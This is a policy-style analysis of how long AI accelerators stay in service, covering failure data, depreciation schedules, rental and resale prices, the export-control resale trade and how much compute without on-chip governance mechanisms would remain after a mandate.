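The longest record is from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average time to failure on Titan of 2.8 years to derive a loss of about 30% a year. That rate does not fit well with the counts in *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses a cleaned version of the Titan data. Of 19,319 GPUs, 3,093 first failed with an uncorrectable memory error and 1,127 by losing contact with the server. The other 78% had no recorded failure. If 30% had failed each year,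 only about 12% would have survived six years.

The 2.8-year figure probably applies only to the GPUs that failed, not to the whole machine. If most units ran for about six years, a 22% failure rate over that time is about 4% a year. Even that may overstate permanent losses, since a memory error does not always ruin a GPU.

Epoch AI used failure data from Titan and the Llama 3 training run to estimate how much of Nvidia's computing power has been lost to broken hardware. It calculated 2.9 years between failures per GPU on Titan and about nine years in the Llama 3 run, and chose five years, between the two, as the average life. It assumed that lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The failures did not necessarily put a GPU permanently out of service, so Epoch regards the Titan and Llama 3 figures as lower bounds on how long GPUs last.

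Assuming an average life of five years, about 9% of chips fail within three years and 75% within six. If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, most chips are new, so these failures remove only about 3% of all the computing power ever installed. The share would be about 18% with an average life of three years and almost zero with nine.

For one year's purchases, however, the differences are large:

| Permanent loss | Basis | Still working after 3 years | After 6 years |
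|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% a year | A100s replaced on Delta | 99% | 98% |
| 0.8% a year | H100s replaced on Delta | 98% | 95% |
| 4% a year | Titan, if every first failure were fatal | 88% | 78% |
| 5% a year | Illustration | 86% | 74% |
| 9% a year | Llama 3, if every GPU or memory fault were fatal | 75% | 57% |
| Average life of 5 years | Epoch AI's assumption | 91% | 25% |

The last row differs from the others because Epoch assumed that failures cluster around the fifth year. None of the measurements shows this, but those on recent chips cover too short a period to rule it out. The annual failure rate for modern GPUs seems most likely to be between 1% and 5%, with hot, heavily used clusters at the upper end.

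### Early failures and wear

Electronic equipment often fails more at the start, when defects show up, and again near the end, when parts wear out. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes early failures in a cluster of thousands of GPUs, where 2% of the hardware initially failed each day. Engineers cut the rate to 0.1% by working through recurring faults. Machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the engineers left them out of large training runs.

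Salpekar and colleagues found a similar concentration, tracing 37 interruptions caused by wrong numerical results to only seven servers. Because a small group of bad machines causes many of the failures, the failure rate of a new cluster overstates the risk for a typical chip. Once operators have removed those machines, the others should last longer than one would predict from the average.

Evidence of wear is more limited. On the Titan supercomputer, GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cage, which suggests that position and cooling affect how long GPUs last. Repeated heating and cooling can also loosen the contact between a GPU and its circuit board.

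Memory can run out of spare capacity too. A100s and H100s each have up to 512 spare rows of memory to replace rows that go bad. When a chip can no longer replace a bad row, operators may have to replace the chip. Cui and colleagues recorded eight failed row replacements on Delta's H100s in 146 days and none on its A100s in 895 days. Delta's H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as its A100s but the same number of spare rows, and they had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU. Newer accelerators might therefore wear out sooner than the A100 has, although Cui and colleagues also found the H100's other parts much more reliable.

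The main gap in these studies is that none follows A100s or H100s for more than two and a half years. The six-year figures for these chips therefore assume that early failure rates continue, and those figures are too optimistic if wear sets in at five years.

Operators can also replace failed chips with spares of the same type. Cui and colleagues calculate that an operator would need 5% extra GPU capacity to keep large jobs running 99.9% of the time. At a loss rate of 0.8% a year, a 5% stock of spares bought before a mandate would keep a cluster of unmodified chips at full capacity for about six years.

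### Where the one-to-three-year claim comes from

A much shorter estimate, in circulation since 2024, comes from the investor account Tech Fund, which quoted an unnamed person described as a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet. This person said that cloud companies run GPUs at 60 to 70% utilization on AI work, and that a GPU used this way lasts one to two years, or three at most. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* brought the quote to a wider audience. Shilov could not verify the person's name and so could not fully trust the claim, but he found it plausible because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more.

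Shilov also compared the claim with Meta's Llama 3 run, in which GPU faults caused 148 interruptions and memory faults another 72. He calculated a failure rate of about 9% a year and about 27% over three years, though compounding lowers the three-year figure to 25%. The calculation assumes that each interruption destroyed a GPU. Even on that assumption, about three quarters of the chips would still work after three years, the claimed maximum.

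The quote then appeared in policy debate. Kshirsagar writes in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a 2025 article from Princeton's technology policy center, that technical analyses "have converged" on one to three years. But the article's evidence for physical wear is the same unnamed architect's remark, so it and the other articles repeating that remark count as one source on this point.

Data from Meta's Llama 3 training run make the claim hard to believe as a statement about hardware. If GPUs lasted 18 months on average and failed at a steady rate, Meta would have lost over 1,600 of its 16,384 H100s in 54 days of the run. With a three-year average, it would have lost about 800. The run had 419 interruptions from all causes in that time.

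In almost two and a half years, Delta's operators replaced only four of its 448 A100s, though nearly all of them should have failed by then if the short lifetime estimate were right. This mostly answers the objection that those earlier GPUs were fairly new and would all wear out later. Delta's lower utilization helps explain the difference from a commercial cluster, but it could hardly account for a gap that large.

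The architect may have meant something else, such as how long a GPU is worth using for the most demanding jobs. One to three years would then be close to the estimates for time in large-scale training, but it would be weak evidence about service life.

### How depreciation works

Under the usual straight-line method, a company reports an equal part of a server's price as a cost in each year of its depreciation life. Kshirsagar's article discusses Microsoft's AI spending of about $80 billion a year and assumes that half goes to computing hardware. The same $40 billion of equipment, with nothing left to sell at the end, would appear in the accounts like this:

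| Depreciation life | Yearly charge | Value left on the books after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13.3 billion | None |
| 4 years | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 years | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| 6 years | $6.7 billion | $20 billion |

Lengthening the depreciation schedule from four years to six lowers the yearly charge by a third, which raises reported profit. The company still pays $40 billion but records the cost over a longer period.

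The length of the depreciation schedule matters most while a company is expanding. A company that buys $40 billion of equipment every year records $40 billion of depreciation in the third year under a three-year schedule, but only $20 billion under a six-year schedule. By the sixth year, it records $40 billion under either schedule. If its purchases grow each year instead, the longer schedule continues to show lower costs.

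### What the companies report

Companies disclose these useful lives in their annual and quarterly reports. The table shows the changes that the five largest buyers made up to early 2025, and later reviews may have altered some of them. The figures for the specialist GPU clouds come from the compilation *GPU Useful Life*.

| Company | Depreciation life of servers | Last change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
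| Amazon | 5 years for some servers and network equipment, 6 for others | Down from 6, January 2025 | Faster technological development, especially in AI |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Up from 5, January 2025 | Review of useful lives |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4, July 2022 | Better software for running the equipment, and advances in technology |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4, January 2023 | Review of useful lives |
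| Oracle | 6 years | Up from 5, June 2024 | Review of useful lives |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | | |
| Lambda | 5 years | | |
| Nebius | 4 years | | |

Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in the same month and in opposite directions, although both were buying large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, so the estimates clearly involve a lot of judgment. The large companies also generally set one life for many kinds of servers, not only those with accelerators but also ordinary ones that host websites and databases. Microsoft and Alphabet settled on six years before the surge in AI spending that followed ChatGPT, so they were probably relying mainly on experience with ordinary servers. Amazon, which shortened its estimate, is the only one of the five that gave AI as a reason.

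The three GPU clouds are more informative because accelerators make up most of their equipment, but their estimates vary the most. Nebius depreciates a GPU in two thirds of the time CoreWeave takes.

### Whether the schedules are too long

Kshirsagar thinks companies are spreading equipment costs over about twice the equipment's true useful life. By his figures, a six-year schedule lets Microsoft report about $6.5 billion less in costs each year than it will need to replace the equipment. He argues that this difference lets Microsoft and other large cloud companies sell AI services at prices new competitors cannot match, while customers are signing long contracts. He says he may be wrong and invites corrections. Some investment analysts share part of the concern. Kshirsagar says Barclays was cutting its 2025 earnings forecasts for AI companies by up to 10% to allow for more realistic depreciation.

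Physical wear gives this argument little support. If 1% of chips failed each year, the average chip would work for about 5.8 years of a six-year schedule. At 9%, it would work for about 4.6 years, so a six-year schedule would be somewhat too long. Physical wear would justify a three-year schedule only if chips failed much faster than anyone has measured.

Obsolescence is the better argument. Kshirsagar notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as an H100. A customer who can rent the newer chip will pay much less for an older one that still works perfectly, and may not want it at all. Accounting rules allow for this, since a useful life is supposed to reflect how long equipment will be worth using.

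Companies and chipmakers reply that older chips move to less demanding work. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that A100s shipped about six years earlier were still in full use. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, since customers will pay more for chips they expect to last. But the claim is consistent with the failure data, and technology experts also expected chips to do several years of lighter work after large-scale training.

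An owner who overpaid for an H100 can still run it for six years if it earns more than its electricity costs. So the critics may be right that profits are overstated even if hardly any chips are switched off early. Rental prices would settle much of the dispute, because they show what an old chip still earns.

### What the books show about switching off

Once a chip is fully depreciated, its cost no longer appears in the accounts, but the owner can keep running it. A regulator who assumed that a six-year depreciation life means retirement after six years could miss chips that run much longer.

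The end of the depreciation schedule does not set a minimum service life either. A company can retire equipment early and report the remaining value as a loss, as Amazon did with some of its servers and network equipment in late 2024. Investors can see that loss, which gives managers a mild reason to keep a chip until its book value reaches zero. But the purchase price is already spent, so it should not affect whether running the chip is profitable.

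A company's books also cover a chip only while the company owns it. If CoreWeave sold a four-year-old GPU, the chip would leave CoreWeave's books and start a new depreciation life on the buyer's. The sale would not change the chip's governance features, but it could make the chip harder to find.

Changes in depreciation schedules are somewhat more useful than the schedules themselves. Amazon's cut from six years to five suggests that its managers expected some equipment to lose its value sooner. Similar cuts at other companies would be a sign that old chips were leaving the large data centers faster, but would not show whether those chips had been scrapped or passed to another owner.

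## When operators keep, resell or retire older accelerators

The owner of a working accelerator decides whether to keep it by comparing what it still earns with what it costs to run. The resale price also matters, because selling is the main alternative to running the chip.

### Running costs and current rents

An owner with spare power and floor space should keep a chip as long as:

rent per hour × share of hours rented > power and hosting cost per hour

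An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its own 700 watts and its share of the power used by the rest of an eight-GPU server. An A100 needs about 0.8 kilowatts, and a B300, the top GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell line, about 1.8. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, within the range American businesses usually pay, and cooling, space and staff add another 10 cents. The second figure is a guess, because hosting terms vary a lot.

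In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* gives an A100 rental price of $1.35 an hour in December 2025, from the price tracker Silicon Data. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a B300 price of $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, from an index by the startup Liquid Compute.

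| Chip | Rent per hour | Running cost per hour | Left over per hour | Left over per hour for each kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.35 | $0.16 | $1.19 | $1.49 |
| H100 | $2.74 | $0.26 | $2.48 | $1.91 |
| B300 | $7.19 | $0.36 | $6.83 | $3.79 |

On these assumptions, an H100 earns about ten times what it costs to run, and an A100 about eight times. Even if customers rented the A100 only a quarter of the time, it would earn twice its running cost. The assumptions look about right compared with one operator's results. IREN, which rents out GPUs from its own data centers, had an 86% gross margin on that business, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, so its direct costs, presumably before depreciation, were about a seventh of revenue. A company that leases its buildings would have a lower margin.

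Some chips are much closer to the point where they no longer cover their running costs. In early September 2026 the cheapest V100 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* rented for 5.3 cents an hour and the cheapest A100 for 13 cents. Electricity would cost about 4 cents an hour for a V100 and 8 cents for an A100, and hosting would raise those totals to about 8 and 16 cents, more than the rent. An owner who could get only those prices might keep the chips running in a building with free space, but would not pay to house them elsewhere. Most owners earn more, because these are the lowest offers among more than 35 providers, and some are probably for capacity that the provider can take back at short notice.

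### When power or space is scarce

An operator whose building is full has a harder choice, because an old chip uses power that could run a newer one. The operator then has to compare what each chip earns per kilowatt. That comparison alone favors replacing both older chips, since a B300 earns twice as much per kilowatt as an H100, but it leaves out the cost of buying the B300.

American listings price an eight-GPU B300 server at $770,000 to $1.2 million, or $96,000 to $150,000 per GPU, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Over five years of continuous rental, the purchase price works out to $2.19 to $3.42 per GPU per hour. Subtracting it lowers the B300's hourly earnings per kilowatt from $3.79 to between $1.89 and $2.58. At current rents, replacing A100s, which earn $1.49 per kilowatt, still pays, while replacing H100s, which earn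 $1.91, increases earnings by between nothing and a third.

That calculation favors the new chip, because it ignores interest and holds the rent at $7.19 for five years. Customers who commit for longer pay much less. IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, told investors that the company had signed contracts at $22 million a year per megawatt for a five-year term and at more than $40 million for a shorter one. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that other five-year contracts paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At $22 million, a B300 would earn only $0.41 to $1.09 per kilowatt after its purchase cost, less than an A100 earns today. But large buyers probably pay less than the listed price for a server, and operators can sell the chips they replace.

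To replace old chips, an operator also has to be able to get new ones. Nieboer and Bain (2026), in *Hot Rocks and Moving Bottlenecks*, argue that if power were the tightest limit on AI, operators would unplug their oldest chips first. Instead, operators are renewing contracts on old chips at higher rates, which suggests that chips are scarcer than power. Nieboer expects power to become the tighter limit again within about two years, as chip production outpaces the construction of buildings with power. Operators would then have more reason to replace old chips early.

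Google doesn't fit this argument well. Amin Vahdat, who runs its AI infrastructure, said in October 2025 that the company was limited by power, land and permits. In the same conversation, transcribed in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*, he said: "Our 7- and 8-year-old TPUs have 100 percent utilization." He added that customers would prefer the latest generation, but "they'll take whatever they can get". Google may have had spare power at the sites with old TPUs, or too few new chips to fill them. Vahdat sells cloud capacity and benefits if demand looks overwhelming. He also didn't say how many TPUs of that age were left, so his remark shows that a chip can be worth running after eight years, but not that most are.

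### Rents and resale prices in 2026

Rents rose for most of 2026. According to Silicon Data figures reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?*, the hourly rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August, and for a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a second set of figures, from Ornn Data, which two articles report differently. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and A100 rents slightly. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives the rises as 54% and 9%. Asianet Newsable instead gives 9% to 143% as the amount by which rents exceeded a six-year straight-line decline. In both accounts, the A100's rent held steady in its sixth year, when a straight-line schedule would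 have put it close to zero.

Before rising, Ornn's hourly rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, then began to recover in April and May. One-year contracts were getting more expensive while hourly rents were falling. An index of one-year H100 contracts from the research firm SemiAnalysis rose by about 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys GPU clouds and their customers to produce the index. It also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so it may hear more than most from people who can't find any.

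Resale prices have held up as well. According to Silicon Data figures in the Italian outlet Multiplayer.it, B200s were selling in October for 158% of their original price. A100s and H100s were worth much more than three-year or five-year straight-line depreciation would imply. The V100, from 2017, still had buyers, and sellers were asking about $200 more for the 32-gigabyte version.

In November there were signs that rents had started to fall. The B300's rent fell 7% from the end of October, after new US export rules left Asian data centers with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese customers. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a newsletter hostile to the AI boom, cites a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by as much as 35%. But the B300 still rented for well above the $4.55 it had cost a year earlier, and an H100 in a building with spare power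 would be worth running until its rent fell by about 90%.

### What executives have claimed

Feeley quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying on John Collison's *Cheeky Pint* podcast on October 12 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta was "probably still going to be using them for a while" after writing them off. The first claim fits the rise in H100 rents from $2.10 to $2.74 between December and October. The second describes Meta's plans, which Zuckerberg decides. He has an interest in making these claims, because Meta's longer depreciation life for servers added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit.

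Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further at the company's Berlin conference on October 21, saying that what people had taken for a four-year life was probably eight years or more. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk* reports that he also called lending against Nvidia hardware the least risky lending there is, and credited the chips' long lives to software updates and the large number of possible users. Among Nvidia data-center GPUs running the current style of AI workload, only the V100 had an eight-year record, and Huang's claim also covers chips that Nvidia has only begun to ship.

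Huang has an unusually direct interest in the eight-year figure. 天极网's *黄仁勋认为GPU折旧周期实际更长？*, on a Chinese technology site, points out that Nvidia guarantees the resale value of its chips in some financing deals. In August, Nvidia signed a memorandum with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, for a platform meant to raise over $500 billion for computing equipment. Lenders will advance more against a chip that lasts eight years than against one that lasts four. The article concludes that "eight years" is a pricing move rather than a technical judgment. That seems right about the motive, though the rents do make the figure plausible.

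Elon Musk told investors in SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on short contracts, that old machines such as the H100 now rent for more than when they were new. The claim is false if "new" means during the first shortage, when H100s rented for over $8 an hour. It may be true of contracts signed when rental prices were near their 2025 low, and Roberts says that IREN recently re-contracted H100s with an AI lab at double the original price.

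The chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, so the oldest were less than six years old. Goedecke cautions that AWS might have been swapping in unused spares, but it could hardly have replaced its whole fleet that way.

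Goedecke also gives examples from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a well-funded owner that replaced working machines after six or seven years. The laboratory replaced Titan after seven years and ran the 27,000 V100s in its successor, Summit, from 2018 to 2024. Titan could have kept running, but the laboratory preferred to spend its money and maintenance effort on newer hardware.

### Princeton's case for shorter lives

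In late 2025, Kshirsagar, of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, again criticized long depreciation schedules. Nvidia had pointed to second-hand buyers for older chips, but he thought there were too few of them. Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of data-center equipment a year. Anyone buying a used H100 also needs power, cooling and staff, and the companies that have those are largely the ones with chips to sell.

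He also compared older chips with used Teslas, which lost value when Tesla cut the price of new ones. He argued that in a building short of power, an H100 would eventually cost more to run than it earned, and its value would fall towards zero. As evidence, he cited the fall in H100 rental prices from over $8 an hour to about $2.10, a price he took to cover operating costs plus a small margin.

The 2026 prices are evidence against that last step. An H100 at $2.10 was already renting for about eight times the running cost assumed above, so the margin was small only if operators had large costs besides power and hosting. Rents then rose despite competition from the newest chips. Kshirsagar cites an estimate that Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient, but customers pay only about twice as much per kilowatt for a B300 as for an H100. Customers evidently have plenty of work on which the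 efficiency gap is much smaller.

His argument about power is stronger. Assuming rents stayed at late-2025 levels for five years, an operator with a full building would have gained by replacing H100s with B300s if each B300 cost less than about $72,000. A large customer may well have paid less than that.

A shortage in 2026 doesn't refute Kshirsagar's prediction either, because he expected rents to fall when supply outran demand. The November price cuts may be the start of that. But his claim is about whether old chips keep enough value for accounting purposes. He accepts that they will find buyers at lower prices, and a regulator counting unmodified chips has to include these chips too.

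### How long a design trains frontier models

Frontier lifespan is a narrower measure than service life. Epoch AI calculated it by matching the 149 top-ten models in its data to the 14 chip designs that trained them. It excluded any design used for such a model in the previous seven months, because that design might be used again. Among designs from the V100 onward, 95% of the gaps between consecutive frontier models trained on the same design were seven months or less.

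Twelve designs remained, seven of them older than the V100. Those seven had a median lifespan of 2.6 years, compared with 3.9 years for the five newer designs (range 2.3 to 4.5). Epoch AI gives more weight to the newer group because its designs trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for the older designs.

Excluding designs still in use biases the result downward, since those designs might last longest. The counts imply that Epoch AI excluded two designs, almost certainly recent ones. If both ended up outlasting the other five, the median of the seven would be the second-longest of the original five lifespans, between 3.9 and 4.5 years. So the median is probably close, but the eventual maximum could be well above 4.5 years. Two smaller problems are that Epoch AI could not determine the hardware used for nine frontier models, and that it counts up to a model's publication,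 weeks or months after training ends, which makes lifespans look slightly longer.

Epoch AI ran the same analysis on a wider set of notable models, not just the ten largest. The median for designs from the V100 onward was only 2.1 years, because the wider set includes chips that few developers used. But developers were still training notable models on at least one design 6.5 years after its release.

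None of this establishes when operators turn chips off. By 2026 the A100 was no longer a frontier chip, but it could still earn several times its running cost. Frontier lifespan is best treated as a minimum for the service life of chips bought soon after release.

### Where chips go when they leave a fleet

A chip that a large company sells often goes on running for a new owner, who may be harder to trace.

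New US export rules left operators in Southeast Asia with B300s they had meant to rent to Chinese firms, and thousands reportedly went up for sale in November 2026. Many of the chips had already been installed, according to a Goldman Sachs note that Freedom Bunker cites. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that one vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. The B300s were new, but older chips can be resold the same way. A Shenzhen reseller who had run out of B300s named the H200, H100 and A100 as the best alternatives.

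An eight-GPU B300 server cost about $3 million in China, so a smuggler could make a gross profit of roughly $1.8 million to $2.2 million by moving one there from the United States.

Confirming where such chips end up is difficult. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes an investigation by the research firm WireScreen into Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller. In October 2026 Runli advertised 80 servers with 640 B300s, supposedly in Malaysia and ready to ship to Russia through Hong Kong. Trade records showed that Runli had shipped servers and semiconductors to Russian companies, including a supplier to the Russian military, but the records did not name the processors' maker. WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips, and the advertisements may have been partly bluff.

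A census of existing chips would rely on chipmakers' records, which list the first buyer. After one or two resales, an unmodified chip could be anywhere, and it has no way to report its location. One of the new US rules requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to move them within those countries, so regulators would learn of some resales if sellers obey it.

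A mandate for on-chip mechanisms could increase the trade in older chips that lack them. Chinese buyers already pay 2.5 to 4 times the American price for restricted chips, and buyers who wanted to avoid on-chip controls would probably pay extra for old chips too. The owners with the most reason to hide their chips could then be the ones who keep them in service longest.

### A range for service life

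The evidence for long lives is also biased, because it comes from chips that survived. It shows that accelerators can run for seven or eight years, but is a poor guide to the average. Rents give another way to estimate it. If the H100's rent halved every year from October 2026, it would fall to the assumed running cost in early 2030. An H100 installed at the start of 2023 would then have run for seven years, and one installed at the start of 2025 for five. If rents fell by 30% a year instead, the same chips would run for about ten and eight years.

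Some providers are already asking customers to commit to dates in that range. In October 2026, a provider in eastern China quoted about $2 per GPU-hour for a five-year lease on 128 H100 servers, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The parties had not yet signed. A signed lease would keep those chips in use until late 2031, although China's shortage makes old chips more valuable there than elsewhere.

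If owners run every working chip for eight years and 1 to 5% fail each year, failures shorten the average service life to between 6.6 and 7.7 years.

Six to eight years is therefore a reasonable range for the average service life of accelerators bought in the mid-2020s. Four years is a reasonable low case if power is scarce, new chips are plentiful and the second-hand market is too weak to absorb what operators remove. For the longest-lived chips, ten years is a better assumption than eight, especially if their lack of governance controls becomes a selling point.

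## How much unmodified compute would remain and what it could do

While sales grow quickly, a service life of six to eight years barely affects the share of computing power that lacks mechanisms. It has much more effect on the amount. Suppose that every accelerator sold since the start of 2026 had carried a working mechanism. By then companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and owners ran each chip for six years, the fleet would change as follows:

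| Start of | All accelerators (millions of H100-equivalents) | Unmodified (millions) | Unmodified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 2027 | 50 | 19.9 | 40% |
| 2028 | 125 | 19.6 | 16% |
| 2029 | 313 | 18.8 | 6% |
| 2030 | 781 | 16.9 | 2% |

In three years the share falls by 94%, but the amount falls by only 6%.

The amount holds up because most of the chips are new. At 2.5-fold growth, 60% of the computing power in service on the day mechanisms arrive is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5), and 84% is less than two years old. Real sales fit this pattern, since companies bought about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or 65%, during 2025. Owners therefore have few old chips to retire. With S for the stock on the day mechanisms arrive, G for the yearly growth factor and L for the service life, the amount is:

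unmodified stock after n years = S × (1 − G^(n−L)) / (1 − G^(−L))

On these assumptions, the unmodified stock takes more than five years to halve. If sales had been flat for a long time beforehand, it would halve in three years. Chip failures would speed this up a little, removing another 3 to 14% over three years at failure rates of 1 to 5% a year.

Each year of delay multiplies S by 2.5, so a three-year delay makes the unmodified stock about 16 times larger. In the example, it would be 313 million H100-equivalents instead of 20 million. Older chips would make up 6% of the fleet three years after the mechanisms arrived, with or without the delay, so a government that tracked only this share would miss most of the delay's effect.

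Whether the amount of unmodified compute or its share of the total matters more depends on the danger. If a fixed amount of compute is enough to train a model that helps people build weapons, it doesn't matter how many governed chips are running elsewhere. But if two rival states mainly fear the other secretly pulling ahead, the share is more informative. A hidden stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would be alarming next to 30 million declared ones, but much less so next to 300 million.

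### What 20 million H100-equivalents could train

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and about half as many on 16-bit numbers. Suppose that a chip's top speed is 10^15, that it averages 30% of this over a training run because it often waits for data or for other chips, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The whole stock could then perform:

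20,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 7,800,000 ≈ 5 × 10^28 operations

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Together, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about 90 runs of that size in three months. Someone has probably trained a larger model since, but developers say little about their newer models.

Smaller runs need very little of the stock. The last column in this table uses the October 2026 transaction price for an H100, $2.74 an hour.

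| Training run | Operations | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Part of the 20 million | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 4,300 | 0.02% | $25 million |
| Ten times the threshold | 10^26 | 43,000 | 0.2% | $250 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 214,000 | 1.1% | $1.3 billion |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10^27 | 2.1 million | 11% | $13 billion |

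Ninety runs is an upper limit. Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, enough for 55 to 75 runs. Most of those chips were already answering users' requests, ranking posts and advertisements, or training other models. Their owners would have to give up the income from that work, so the rental price is a fair guide to what a Grok 4-sized run costs even a developer that owns its chips. Only states and large companies can spend $1.3 billion on such a run.

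The chips are also spread across many owners and buildings. Even with better methods for training over slow connections, nobody could combine the whole stock into one machine.

The unit is rough because Epoch AI bases it on chips' theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The 10^15 figure is conservative in one respect, since Epoch's researchers understand that major labs now train with 8-bit numbers too. The unit overrates chips with fast arithmetic and slow memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, for example, seems to use cheaper memory that suits only the early stage of answering a request.

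These caveats matter little if someone has already trained a dangerous model and wants to run many copies. A copy usually fits in one server or rack, so the chips don't all have to be in one place. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing that year to serve around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 20 million unmodified H100-equivalents could support more than twenty services of that size.

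The remaining share of unmodified compute is less worrying when compared with what leading developers use. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, one frontier run in the spring of 2028 would use as much compute as the entire 2025 stock could supply in 90 days. After that, the 2025 chips alone could not complete a frontier run in 90 days, though they could still train any model that was possible in 2025.

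### Where the chips are and who uses them

A few large sites and companies hold much of the stock, which makes a training run harder to hide. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data on large data centers, eight sites had roughly 210,000 H100-equivalents or more at the end of 2025, about enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owned all eight. Inspectors or facility-level equipment at these sites would cover most of the places where a developer could train such a model at a single site in 90 days.

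The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Hyperion could then complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five days. A regulator who inspected it once a month could miss the whole run, so records of what the chips had done would matter more than visits.

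Ownership is also getting more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated from data on chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% was still about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for some 27 training runs the size of Grok 4's if it were all in one place. By September 2026, Epoch AI had located 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. Outsiders have yet to map the sites that hold the rest, though those sites are not necessarily secret.

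Ownership and use differ, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Epoch's median estimates of what the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025 were:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
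| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total running if chips take one quarter to install. That left around 10 million with other users. Epoch guesses that their uses include running freely downloadable models, recommending content, generating images and video, and work in biology and robotics. Most of these users could not train a frontier model, but a rule that covered only the five developers would leave out more than half of the world's AI computing power.

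Computing power may become more concentrated. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs grows a third faster than the total. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. A regulator could then check most of the world's computing power by dealing with the two companies and those they rent from. But chips that the two companies no longer wanted would still be running elsewhere, probably with owners whom regulators know less well.

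### When a given capability needs less computing

Better training methods work against concentration because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. Price data give a rough idea of how fast this happens. Epoch estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so even at the slowest rate, smaller models, better software and thinner profit margins would account for a nearly sevenfold decline each year.

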